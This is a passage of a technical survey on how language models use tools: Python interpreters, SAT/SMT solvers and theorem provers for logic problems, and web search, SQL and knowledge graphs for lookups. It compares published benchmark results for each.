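Neither example supports the argument very well, because the mistakes come from the details of the code at least as much as from the choice between calculator and algorithm. The factorial program failed because `/` in Python produces a floating-point number, which can't hold a result with 591 digits. Whole-number division, written `//`, would have given the exact answer with the same method. The prime starts at the fourth decimal of π, so testing one position after another would have found it in four calls.

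The paper's experiment doesn't settle the question either. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions of both kinds, then trained it further to prefer whichever kind a larger model judged more suitable for each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems where the model wrote executable code, and the percentage where it did so and answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Wrote code, before → after preference training | Code and right answer, before → after |
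|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 → 80.1 | 70.4 → 77.4 |
| MATH500 | 64.0 → 70.5 | 58.2 → 63.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 6.6 → 26.7 |

On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the share of solutions that contained code rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, which the paper wrongly presents as a gain in accuracy. Right answers with code rose from 6.6 to 26.7 percent, or from two to eight of the 30 problems. On GSM8K and MATH500, the model mainly wrote code more often. The proportion of its code solutions that were right stayed about the same, going from 98 to 97 percent on GSM8K and from 91 to 90 percent on MATH500. If the model had learned to choose better between the two kinds of use, that proportion should have risen. The table also leaves out problems the model solved in text alone, so it doesn't show whether overall accuracy improved.

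### What a tool makes reachable

Lin and Xu argue that no amount of training would let a model without tools do everything that a model with tools can, and they offer two proofs.

The first concerns a model's support, the set of texts it can generate with a probability above zero. Almost any text has some tiny probability, so the paper also defines an empirical support, which contains only texts with a probability of at least some threshold ε. It builds on earlier work which holds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, can change the probabilities of texts within a model's support but cannot add new texts to it.

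A model with a tool can ignore it, so it can still write anything that it could write without one. To show that it can also do more, the proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new input with a random string of m bits and always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose a problem asks for the oracle's answer to a particular input. A model that can call the oracle gets the string for certain. A model without it can only guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p is the probability that the model with the tool writes a certain correct solution, the same model without it writes that solution with probability

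q = p × 2⁻ᵐ

For m = 128, the factor is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. If the threshold ε lies between q and p, the solution is inside the empirical support of one model and outside that of the other.

The proof works because nobody can derive the oracle's answer by reasoning. The closest real equivalent of a random oracle is a lookup, such as yesterday's exchange rate, which a model must either fetch or guess. But a model can work through a multiplication in text, as a person can with pencil and paper, so the second argument is more relevant to calculation.

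That argument is based on token counts. A loop that checks every number from 1 to N takes a few dozen tokens to write, whether N is ten or ten million. A model that writes out each check itself needs a number of tokens proportional to N. At ten tokens per check, a limit of 16,384 tokens would allow about 1,600 checks. Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible under a token budget B if the model can write out some version of it, including everything sent to and from the tool, in at most B tokens. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which only the program fits. The theorem as printed seems to say that a single size exceeds every budget, but the proof chooses the size after the budget, which gives only the weaker claim stated here.

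The amount of text a model must write to use a program is not always constant either. One of the paper's examples solves a system of 1,000 equations with a single command. That command is enough if the million coefficients are already in the interpreter's memory, but if the model has to type them in, the input alone exceeds the budget. The theorem also compares strategies rather than answers, so a model without tools may still solve a problem by a shorter route when the long one exceeds the budget. For example, adding up the numbers from 1 to N one by one takes more text as N grows, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the same total in one line.

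The main limitation of both proofs is that they show only that a good solution is feasible, not that a trained model will find it. A solution counts as feasible if the model has any chance above zero of writing the right program, even one in a trillion. Gao and colleagues had already found this problem in the early OpenAI model text-davinci-001, which was poor at writing code. It solved 26.5 percent of GSM8K problems with text reasoning but only 8.6 percent with programs. Its successor, text-davinci-002, solved 46.9 percent with text and 65.8 percent with programs.

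Lin and Xu tested their claim with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. With a large k, it roughly shows which problems a model can solve at all. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to use Python and compared it with a text-only Qwen3-8B on two years of AIME problems and on Omni-MATH-512, a selection of 512 very hard competition problems. The table gives the results in percent.

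| Benchmark | One attempt: Python | One attempt: text | 256 attempts: Python | 256 attempts: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

The model with Python was ahead at every number of attempts. On AIME, the gap after 256 attempts is two or three problems out of 30, and because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, some successes after that many attempts could be luck. Omni-MATH-512 provides stronger evidence. With 256 attempts per problem, 15.4 percent of the set was solved only by the model with Python, and 1.8 percent, about nine problems, only by the text model. In principle, the model with Python could have solved those nine without using Python, but in practice a model does not keep every ability it had before training.

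The comparison also mixes the effect of the tool with that of training. The text model appears to be the ordinary Qwen3-8B, without the extra reinforcement learning that the Python model received. This probably exaggerates the gap for a single attempt. It may matter less for 256 attempts, since earlier studies found that such training can make text models do worse than versions without it when both get many tries. The limit of 16,384 tokens per response also puts long text solutions at a disadvantage. A higher limit might let the text model catch up on some problems, though not on those that need millions of steps.

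Python helped even on problems that needed little computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each Omni-MATH problem suits a standard algorithm. Python's advantage was largest on the highest-rated problems, but it was still about 9 percentage points on the lowest-rated ones after 256 attempts. In one solution to a low-rated problem, the model used Python to test a conjecture on several special cases before turning to an algebraic proof.

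## Translating logic and constraint problems for a solver

A Python program has to spell out the steps that lead to an answer, but for many questions those steps aren't obvious. In a seating puzzle or a question about company rules, the task is to find what follows from a list of conditions. The model only has to write these conditions as logical formulas, and a symbolic solver can then search for the answer.

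### Kinds of solver

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes conditions built from true-or-false statements using "and", "or" and "not", and looks for a way to make all the conditions true at once. Suppose Ann or Bob is on duty, they are never on duty together, and Ann is off today. The solver will report that these conditions can all hold, with Bob on duty.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, does the same for formulas that can also contain numbers, lists and other kinds of data. According to *Z3Guide* (2025), a paper on a teaching environment for Z3, programmers have relied on SMT solvers since the early 2000s to analyse and test software. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives the example of counting the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets in boxes of four and boxes of six. The formulation is 4x + 6y = 50, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers. The solver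 can find one solution, such as two small boxes and seven large ones. To count them all, a program can exclude each solution it has found and run the solver again until none is left, which gives a total of four.

A first-order prover, such as Prover9 or Vampire, searches for a proof using statements about all or some members of a group, like "every manager is an employee". With enough time and memory, a good prover can confirm any conclusion that follows from the premises. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can recognise every conclusion that doesn't follow, so a failed search may mean only that the prover stopped too early.

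### Testing whether a conclusion follows

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Nobody can list every situation, so the software looks for a counterexample, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion, and the solver checks whether they can all be true together. If the solver returns "unsat", no counterexample exists and the conclusion follows.

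If it replies "sat", the conclusion doesn't follow, but it may be either false or undetermined. A second test settles this by adding the conclusion itself to the premises. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, also check first that the premises can hold together at all. The possible results are:

| Premises plus the claim | Premises plus its negation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| sat | unsat | The claim follows |
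| unsat | sat | The premises contradict the claim |
| sat | sat | The premises leave the claim undetermined |
| unsat | unsat | The premises contradict each other |

As an example, suppose that every manager is an employee, no employee is paid hourly, and Dana is a manager. Is Dana paid hourly? In first-order logic, the premises are:

```
∀x (Manager(x) → Employee(x))
∀x (Employee(x) → ¬Hourly(x))
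Manager(dana)
```

Here ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The claim is `Hourly(dana)`.

The premises are consistent. For example, they are all true in a company where the only person, Dana, is an employee and a manager and isn't paid hourly. The negation of the claim, `¬Hourly(dana)`, is also true there, so the first test returns "sat" and the claim doesn't follow from the premises.

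For the second test, the model adds the claim itself. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, the whole formulation is:

```
(declare-sort Person 0)
(declare-const dana Person)
(declare-fun Manager (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun Employee (Person) Bool)
(declare-fun Hourly (Person) Bool)
(assert (forall ((x Person)) (=> (Manager x) (Employee x))))
(assert (forall ((x Person)) (=> (Employee x) (not (Hourly x)))))
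(assert (Manager dana))
(assert (Hourly dana))
(check-sat)
```

The first rule applies to everyone, so Dana, who is a manager, is also an employee. By the second rule, Dana is not paid hourly. The last assertion is that Dana is paid hourly, so the assertions cannot all be true and the solver returns "unsat". This means the premises contradict the claim, so the answer is no.

The claim "Dana is paid monthly" would be undetermined. Both tests return "sat" because the premises don't include the rule that someone who isn't paid hourly gets a monthly salary, though a reader might guess it.

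If someone added a premise that Dana is paid hourly, the premises would contradict each other. No situation would then make them all true, so no claim could have a counterexample, and the solver would confirm any claim it was given. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* by having provers try to derive the statement "False" from the premises. If a prover succeeds, the premises are contradictory.

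The analytical questions in the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT) use the same distinctions. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds, which ask what must be true, must be false, could be true or could be false. An option must be true if the formulas become unsatisfiable when the solver adds its negation, and it could be true if they remain satisfiable when the solver adds the option itself.

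Testing both a claim and its negation with a solver can expose a bad translation. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) had small models translate problems from ProntoQA, where every claim is either true or false, and in one condition ran Z3 twice, once with the claim negated. If Z3 returns "sat" both times, the formulas have lost something in the text.

### Why solvers are often fast

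If 100 statements can each be true or false, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Checking one combination is easy, but nobody knows a method that solves every such problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Many researchers had assumed the stronger claim that the time must grow exponentially in the worst case, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI systems refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time method exists.

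In practice, a solver usually needs to try only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Given that Dana is a manager, each of the two rules leaves only one possibility, so the solver sets "employee" to true and "hourly" to false without trying the alternatives. On harder problems it has to guess some values. When a guess leads to a contradiction, a modern SAT solver works out which earlier choices caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. If the combination involves three values, the condition rules out an eighth of all the possibilities.

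These solvers work well on timetables, circuits and similar problems, because most conditions involve only a few items and the same conflicts keep coming up. Researchers can't fully explain why they work so well, and some small problems remain very hard. For example, a person sees at once that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that with resolution, the proof method behind most of these solvers, the number of steps needed to show this grows exponentially with the number of holes.

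The problems in language-model benchmarks are usually easy for a solver. Ni and colleagues gave Z3 a limit of 30 seconds per program, and one of the 4,600 programs that GPT-4o wrote for LSAT questions ran out of time.

### Three systems from 2023

*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem solving into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. In chain of thought, the language model does all three. When the model writes a Python program, it parses and plans, and the interpreter runs the program. In SatLM, the model only parses the text, and the Z3 solver plans and executes the steps.

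In tests with Codex, SatLM solved 69.4 percent of GSM-SYS, a set of school word problems that call for systems of equations, compared with 46.5 percent for text reasoning and 43.4 percent for Python programs. On GSM8K, where the story often gives the steps in order, it had no advantage over programs (71.8 against 72.7 percent). On ProofWriter, where the task is to decide whether a claim follows from a list of facts and rules, SatLM scored 99.7 percent and text reasoning 80.1 percent. Unlike a Python interpreter, Z3 can also detect when the formulas have no solution or more than one, and the system can then decline to answer.

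*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a different solver for each kind of problem. The model translates the text into that solver's language, and then fixed rules or a model turn the result into an ordinary answer. If the solver rejects the formulation, the system falls back on text reasoning. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent, and the share of its formulations that the solver could run on the first attempt.

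| Benchmark | Solver | Text reasoning | Logic-LM | Formulations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (chains of simple rules) | Pyke | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter (facts and rules) | Pyke | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 |
| FOLIO (expert-written arguments) | Prover9 | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | python-constraint | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| AR-LSAT (law school questions) | Z3 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 |

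The paper reports an average relative improvement of 10.44 percent over GPT-4's text reasoning, or about five percentage points. On AR-LSAT, the solver accounted for only about 20 of Logic-LM's 43 points, because it ran just 32.6 percent of the formulations and got 60 percent of those right. The other 23 points came from the fallback to text reasoning. The clearest support for delegation comes from ProofWriter, where Logic-LM's lead over text reasoning grew from 7.1 percent on problems that needed no deduction to 39.4 percent on those that needed the deepest deduction.

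*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times. Prover9 checks whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain under each translation, and the most common result is the answer. On 360 ProofWriter problems, GPT-4 scored 98.3 percent with the prover, 26 percent above its score when reasoning in text, according to the paper, and its accuracy hardly fell as the proofs got longer. On 182 FOLIO problems, it scored 72.5 percent with the prover and 75.3 percent in text, a difference that could be due to chance. ProofWriter's sentences are short and computer-generated, so they are easier to translate than FOLIO's.

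LINC also includes a control in which the model wrote the formulas and then judged the conclusion itself. This was no better than answering immediately, so the benefit came from running the prover. Even if a model's verdict looks formal, it isn't guaranteed to follow from the formulas unless the solver was run.

### Reasoning models with and without a solver

Those systems used models that were weak at long deductions. More recent experiments test whether a solver still helps reasoning models.

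In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered every question five times in text and also wrote SMT-LIB programs for the Z3 solver. The solver's effect ranged from a 34.8 percent gain on ProofWriter to a 44.5 percent loss on FOLIO. Three of the five models gained substantially on ProofWriter, but most did better in text on FOLIO and ProntoQA. On StrategyQA, which asks everyday questions that need background knowledge, o3-mini did slightly better with the solver and the other models did worse.

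The loss on FOLIO does not necessarily contradict Logic-LM's gain on the same benchmark, because Logic-LM used a different formal language and could fall back on reasoning in text. The choice of language can greatly affect accuracy. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports 90 percent accuracy on LogicalDeduction when the model translated every question for a SAT solver, and 42 percent when it used first-order logic. On ProofWriter, first-order logic did better, with 95.5 percent against 68.3 percent. A poor result with one solver is therefore weak evidence against solvers in general.

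Ni and colleagues report the closest comparison for strong models, on the 230 AR-LSAT questions. In the text condition, each model reasoned step by step after seeing three worked examples. In the solver condition, each model drafted ten plans and wrote a Z3 program for each plan. The system kept only the programs under which exactly one answer option passed the test, then took a majority vote among them.

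| Model | Text reasoning (%) | Z3 programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-plus | 49.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 93.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95.7 | 95.4 |

The comparison favours the solver condition, which had ten attempts while the text condition had one. In a separate test with GPT-4o, however, extra text attempts helped little. Accuracy rose from 34.1 percent with one text answer to 38.4 percent with a vote among 20, while the solver method rose from 39.9 to 78.0 percent. The solver method also used about three times as many tokens.

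Much of that gain depends on the format of the exam. With GPT-4 and 20 programs, accuracy was 78.4 percent when the system filtered out the programs it normally discards, and 45.1 percent when it kept all 20. The filter works because exactly one option is right. Most questions people ask outside an exam have no list of options to check a translation against.

The benchmark left Kimi-K2.5 no room to improve, so the model's result doesn't show that solvers have stopped being useful to the best models. When Ni and colleagues checked the answer key, they corrected eight answers and removed one question that didn't match its text. A model that answered all 229 remaining questions correctly would score about 96 percent on the original key, which would mark eight of those answers wrong. Kimi-K2.5 scored roughly that with either method.

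A solver can help more on puzzles with many possible arrangements. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on 1,000 puzzles from ZebraLogic. Each puzzle gives clues about a row of houses and asks who lives in each one and which pet, drink or other feature goes with them. GPT-4o solved 28.2 percent of the puzzles when it reasoned in text and 71.7 percent when it wrote Python code for a constraint solver. On the hard puzzles, the figures were 8.9 and 62.1 percent. Part of the gain came from a worked example in the prompt. Without it, the Python method solved 38.1 percent of the puzzles.

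The result reversed on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions in ordinary language. GPT-4o scored 81.8 percent when it answered in text and 27.4 percent when it wrote programs in the logic language Prolog. These questions depend on facts and word meanings that the text does not state. He and Wang conclude that a solver helps only when a problem has a large search space and needs little implicit reasoning.

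Their puzzle results also show how much success depends on the way a program searches. A puzzle with H houses and F features has (H!)^F possible arrangements, or about 8 million for four houses and five features. GPT-4o's Prolog programs solved 70 percent of the puzzles of that size. With a sixth feature there are 191 million arrangements, and the programs solved none. Across the whole table, they solved at least 65 percent at every size up to 8 million arrangements and none at any size above 100 million. The Prolog programs probably tried too many complete arrangements and ran out of time, since worse translation would be unlikely to cause such a sudden drop. The Python programs used a library that can abandon a partial arrangement as soon as it breaks a clue, and solved 12.5 percent of the largest puzzles, which have about 10¹⁷ arrangements.

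Training a model to use solvers can matter more than its size, at least on familiar puzzles. Sun and Meel trained Qwen3.5-9B on SAT-Bench, whose yes-or-no puzzles ask whether a set of conditions can hold together. Using solvers, the trained model got 97.2 percent of new SAT-Bench puzzles right, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna (92.0) and Claude Sonnet 5 (93.0), which apparently answered without tools. On Enigmata, a broader collection that includes sudoku and sliding-tile puzzles, it scored 59.9 percent, behind the two larger models at 70.9 and 72.5. Because these results compare different models, they can't show how much a solver would help either of the larger ones.

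The Sequent-Prover experiments by Ganguly and colleagues leave a similar gap because they include no matching text-only condition. The largest Qwen model tested got 99.1 percent of its answers right with Z3 across 37 benchmarks, before any extra training, but it might have done nearly as well without Z3.

### Deduction or translation as the weaker link

The best argument for always delegating deduction is that a model's errors add up over a long chain of steps, while a solver's steps are valid however many there are. A deeper deduction doesn't necessarily give the model more text to translate. That would explain why text reasoning fell so far behind on the deepest ProofWriter problems. Delegation also makes answers easier to check. To check the answer about Dana, a person has to compare three formulas with three sentences, rather than follow every inference in a long text solution. On this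 view, even a model that usually reasons well should use a solver, because the call takes little compute and removes one source of error.

The argument against delegation is that it helps only if the model translates a problem correctly more often than it reasons through it correctly, leaving aside lucky answers. As models reason better, that condition becomes harder to meet. GPT-4 already failed to meet it on ProntoQA in 2023, scoring 98.8 percent when it reasoned in text and 83.2 percent when it used the solver, even though the solver could run every translation. A translation has to include obvious premises that text reasoning can leave unstated, and there may be several reasonable ways to write each formula. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives three for "every student passed some exam". One treats "passed some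 exam" as a single property, so it can't express which exam a student passed.

Brunello and colleagues point out that incorrect formulas can still produce the right verdict, which also weakens the checking argument. The formulas therefore need checking even when the final answer is right.

Better models should improve at translation too, so the advantage need not keep shifting towards solving problems in text. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), small models often wrote formulas the solver couldn't read. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right solver for 97.7 percent of problems, almost as often as GPT-4o, but solved far fewer of them. Even so, a weak translator can outperform a stronger model working in text when the search is hard enough. In He and Wang's experiment, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 35.2 percent of the ZebraLogic puzzles with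 Python, more than GPT-4o solved in text.

The evidence favours the solver for puzzles that state all their conditions and have millions of arrangements, and reasoning in text for everyday-language arguments that need only a few steps. Many real questions, such as whether a contract allows a particular payment, combine long rules with unstated assumptions, so a system could try both methods. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 made different kinds of mistakes on FOLIO when reasoning in text than when using the prover, though its overall accuracy was about the same. A disagreement between the two answers would therefore be a good reason to recheck the formulas.

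## Looking facts up in search engines and databases

The result of a lookup depends on what somebody stored and when, unlike the result of a calculation. Even a correct query for last year's sales or a football score can therefore return a wrong or outdated figure, or nothing.

### Search engines

The model searches the web or a document collection by writing a short query. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025), the model writes `WikipediaSearch[...]` with a keyword between the brackets and leaves its answer blank until the result arrives.

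Search engines rank documents by keywords, by meaning, or by both. The usual keyword formula, BM25, scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and gives more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to convert the query and every passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings.

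The model can answer from the snippets (the few lines of text that come with each result) or make another call to open a page. Answering from snippets takes fewer calls, but snippets are often old. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), open models answered 262 sports questions from snippets alone, and 53 of the answers (20.2 percent) were out of date. When the models cited a page they had opened, 1 answer in 48 was out of date. The models chose which pages to open, so the two groups of questions may also have differed in difficulty.

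### Databases

Most business data sits in tables, which programs query in a language called SQL. The model receives the names of the tables and their columns and writes a query, and the database returns the matching rows or a figure calculated from them. Suppose a shop has this table, called `orders`, with amounts in euros:

| id | country | order_date | status | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DE | 2025-02-11 | paid | 400 |
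| 2 | DE | 2025-06-30 | cancelled | 250 |
| 3 | DE | 2025-12-31 | paid | 300 |
| 4 | FR | 2025-08-09 | paid | 500 |
| 5 | DE | 2026-01-04 | paid | 150 |

The owner asks how much the shop sold to German customers in 2025. A model might write:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE country = 'DE'
  AND order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31';
```

The database returns 950, but the right answer is 700. The query lacks the condition `status = 'paid'`, so it includes a 250-euro order that a customer cancelled. There is no error message, and 950 is as believable as 700. A person who knows the shop would automatically leave out cancelled orders, but the model can't learn to do so from the column names.

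Another mistake would be to filter for `'Germany'` instead of `'DE'`, which would match no rows. SQL gives the sum of no rows as NULL, its marker for a missing value, and the model could misreport that as zero sales.

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question into a database query. By late 2024, the best systems scored about 90 percent on Spider, a 2018 benchmark with fairly small, tidy databases. Its successor, Spider 2.0, came out at that time and uses company databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. An agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved only about a fifth of its tasks, though newer models probably do much better. Scores on such benchmarks can be too high because they usually depend on whether the model's query returns the same results as a reference query. The faulty query above would have counted as correct if no customer had cancelled an order.

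### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Georgia, capital, Tbilisi. Because many things share a name, Wikidata, the free knowledge graph run by the Wikimedia Foundation, gives each one an identifier. The model first has to find the right identifier, often with a separate search. It then writes a triple with a gap in it, using a query language called SPARQL:

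```
SELECT ?capital WHERE { wd:Q230 wdt:P36 ?capital . }
```

Q230 is the country of Georgia, P36 is the relation "capital", and `?capital` stands for the missing part. The tool finds every triple that fits and returns the missing part, in this case the identifier for Tbilisi. The US state of Georgia is Q1428, and the same query with that identifier returns Atlanta. Both queries are valid and return true results, but only one result answers the user's question.

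An empty return means only that the graph contains no matching triple. Unlike a solver's "unsat", it proves nothing about the question.

### Rare and well-known subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the classic study of when lookup helps, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) turned Wikidata triples into about 14,000 questions, called PopQA. They used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page to measure how well known it was. A version of GPT-3, working from memory, correctly answered 19 percent of the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects. Larger models remembered more about popular subjects but hardly more about obscure ones.

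The researchers then put the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph before each question. This corrected 17 percent of GPT-3's answers and turned 10 percent from right to wrong, a net gain of seven percentage points. The paragraph helped most with obscure subjects, and made little difference or lowered accuracy for well-known ones.

They also reported how often the paragraph contained the answer in each group of questions. From those figures we can work out approximately how GPT-3 did with good and bad paragraphs:

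| | Share of questions | Right from memory | Right with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph contained the answer | 42% | 51% | 84% |
| Paragraph did not contain the answer | 58% | 22% | 10% |

A useless paragraph therefore halved the model's accuracy. When a model can already answer a question correctly, a search adds little and can lead it to a wrong answer, so Mallen and colleagues skipped the search for questions about subjects above a certain popularity. They set the threshold separately for each relation, and their best system reached 46.5 percent accuracy, about five points more than any system that treated all questions alike.

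Later studies mostly find the same pattern. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to use tools raised its score on PopQA by 3.7 percent. But on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, the 70-billion-parameter version without this training scored 88.8 percent when it reasoned without tools and 77.7 percent when it had them. On *ADAM* (2025), a benchmark of biographical questions, GPT-4 scored about 65 percent on little-known people and over 90 percent on famous ones. Retrieval narrowed the gap but didn't close it. An exception is *Beyond Questions* (2026), in which Llama 4 Scout could state very few facts about any subject, popular or obscure.

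Search engines also have trouble with obscure subjects. *RPDR* (2026) found that ordinary dense retrievers do poorly on rare names and that BM25, which matches exact words, does better. Mallen and colleagues had found the same for the least popular subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrieval alone doesn't solve the problem of rare facts, because the retriever tends to miss them too.

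The reason models fail on rare facts also seems to have changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They count it as recalled only if the model can also supply it in answer to plain questions, asked in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

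Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered immediately, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the stored rare ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. A strong model can therefore sometimes recall a rare fact by reasoning more instead of searching, though Calderon and colleagues did not test search. Their benchmark contains only facts that don't change and that appear in Wikipedia.

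### Accuracy with and without search

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published by Google DeepMind, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on two sets of questions, one answered from memory and the other with a search tool. The table gives the scores of five models, in percent.

| Model | Questions from memory | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
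| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 |

Because the questions differ, the gap within a row doesn't measure the benefit of search. But scores across all 15 models varied much less with search (60.0 to 83.8 percent) than from memory (15.8 to 76.4 percent). This suggests that a model with a poor memory for facts can make up much of the difference by looking them up.

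Studies that ask models the same questions with and without search find that the gain depends mainly on how much the model doesn't already know. *Retrieved but Not Read* tests facts that change, such as sports results and companies' quarterly revenue, and search raised accuracy on them by 27.0 to 42.1 percentage points. The gains are much smaller on established knowledge. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of knowledge across academic disciplines, web search added 1.50 to 5.17 points for five frontier models. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a literature search product, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 208 scientific claims. The model judged 87.6 percent of them correctly from memory and 93.1 percent with ordinary web search.

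The benefit of looking facts up also varies between models. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion research. Access to the literature raised the average score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to 48.5, but did not significantly improve GPT-5.4's score.

A search tool can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the tool's quality. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with three search tools. The model answered 48.6 percent of the questions correctly without search and 70.1 percent with OpenAI's own web search, but only 41.0 percent with Tavily and 36.1 percent with DDG, apparently DuckDuckGo. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, improved with all three, though its best score was only 42.4 percent. Accuracy also varied widely among systems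 with search in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which asks about recent news. Their scores ranged from 11 to 90 percent, partly because some models failed to write valid calls.

Even a model that always searches may not find the right information. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on providing the bibliographic details of scientific papers. For recent papers, all three searched more than 97 percent of the time, but only 65 percent of the details were right. GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2 percent of the popular papers. It was 85.1 percent accurate on the entries it didn't search for, nearly all of which were for popular papers.

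### When a search makes the answer worse

Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, describe two ways in which a search can prevent a model from answering correctly. In both examples, Qwen3-8B directed other copies of itself to search the web and write code. In one, the model could answer correctly from memory, but the search returned a wrong value for an identifier, and the code tool used it to compute a wrong result. In the other, searches for an obscure historical fact found nothing useful and the model gave no answer, although it had answered correctly without tools.

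An empty search is weak evidence against a remembered answer, since the query may have been badly worded or the page missing from the index. Trying another query is more sensible, and the same model did this when another question asked for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, Qwen3-8B guessed the Tower of London. With search, it got three empty results, then identified the band as Danko Jones from Toronto and found Casa Loma. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. Overall, search helped more than it hurt. When Żywot and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell from 23.0 to 13.3 percent on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, and from 14.0 to 4.0 percent on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several documents.

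Small models may fail to use a search result even when it contains the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model passages that were certain to contain the answer. With the passages, the model correctly answered 14.6 percent of the questions it had got wrong without them, and 58.4 percent of the questions it had got right without them. Telling a 3-billion-parameter model to ignore unhelpful passages made almost no difference.

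In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), by contrast, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters improved from 47.9 to 74.7 percent when the researchers gave it evidence that a larger model had collected. Differences between the two studies could explain much of this contrast. Pandey compressed the models to save memory and accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly. A looser standard would have raised the 14.6 percent to about 21. In the other study, the evidence came from searches that had already led the larger model to a correct answer, so it was probably clearer than a typical search result. Small models can evidently use good evidence under some conditions, but it isn't safe to assume that they will.

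### Fetching two figures and dividing them

Many questions need both lookup and calculation. In an invented example, someone asks how much electricity a town used per resident in 2024. The model searches for the town's consumption and finds 540 million kilowatt-hours for 2024. It then searches for the population and finds 120,000, also for 2024. The years match and the units are right, so it divides consumption by population and gets 4,500 kilowatt-hours per person.

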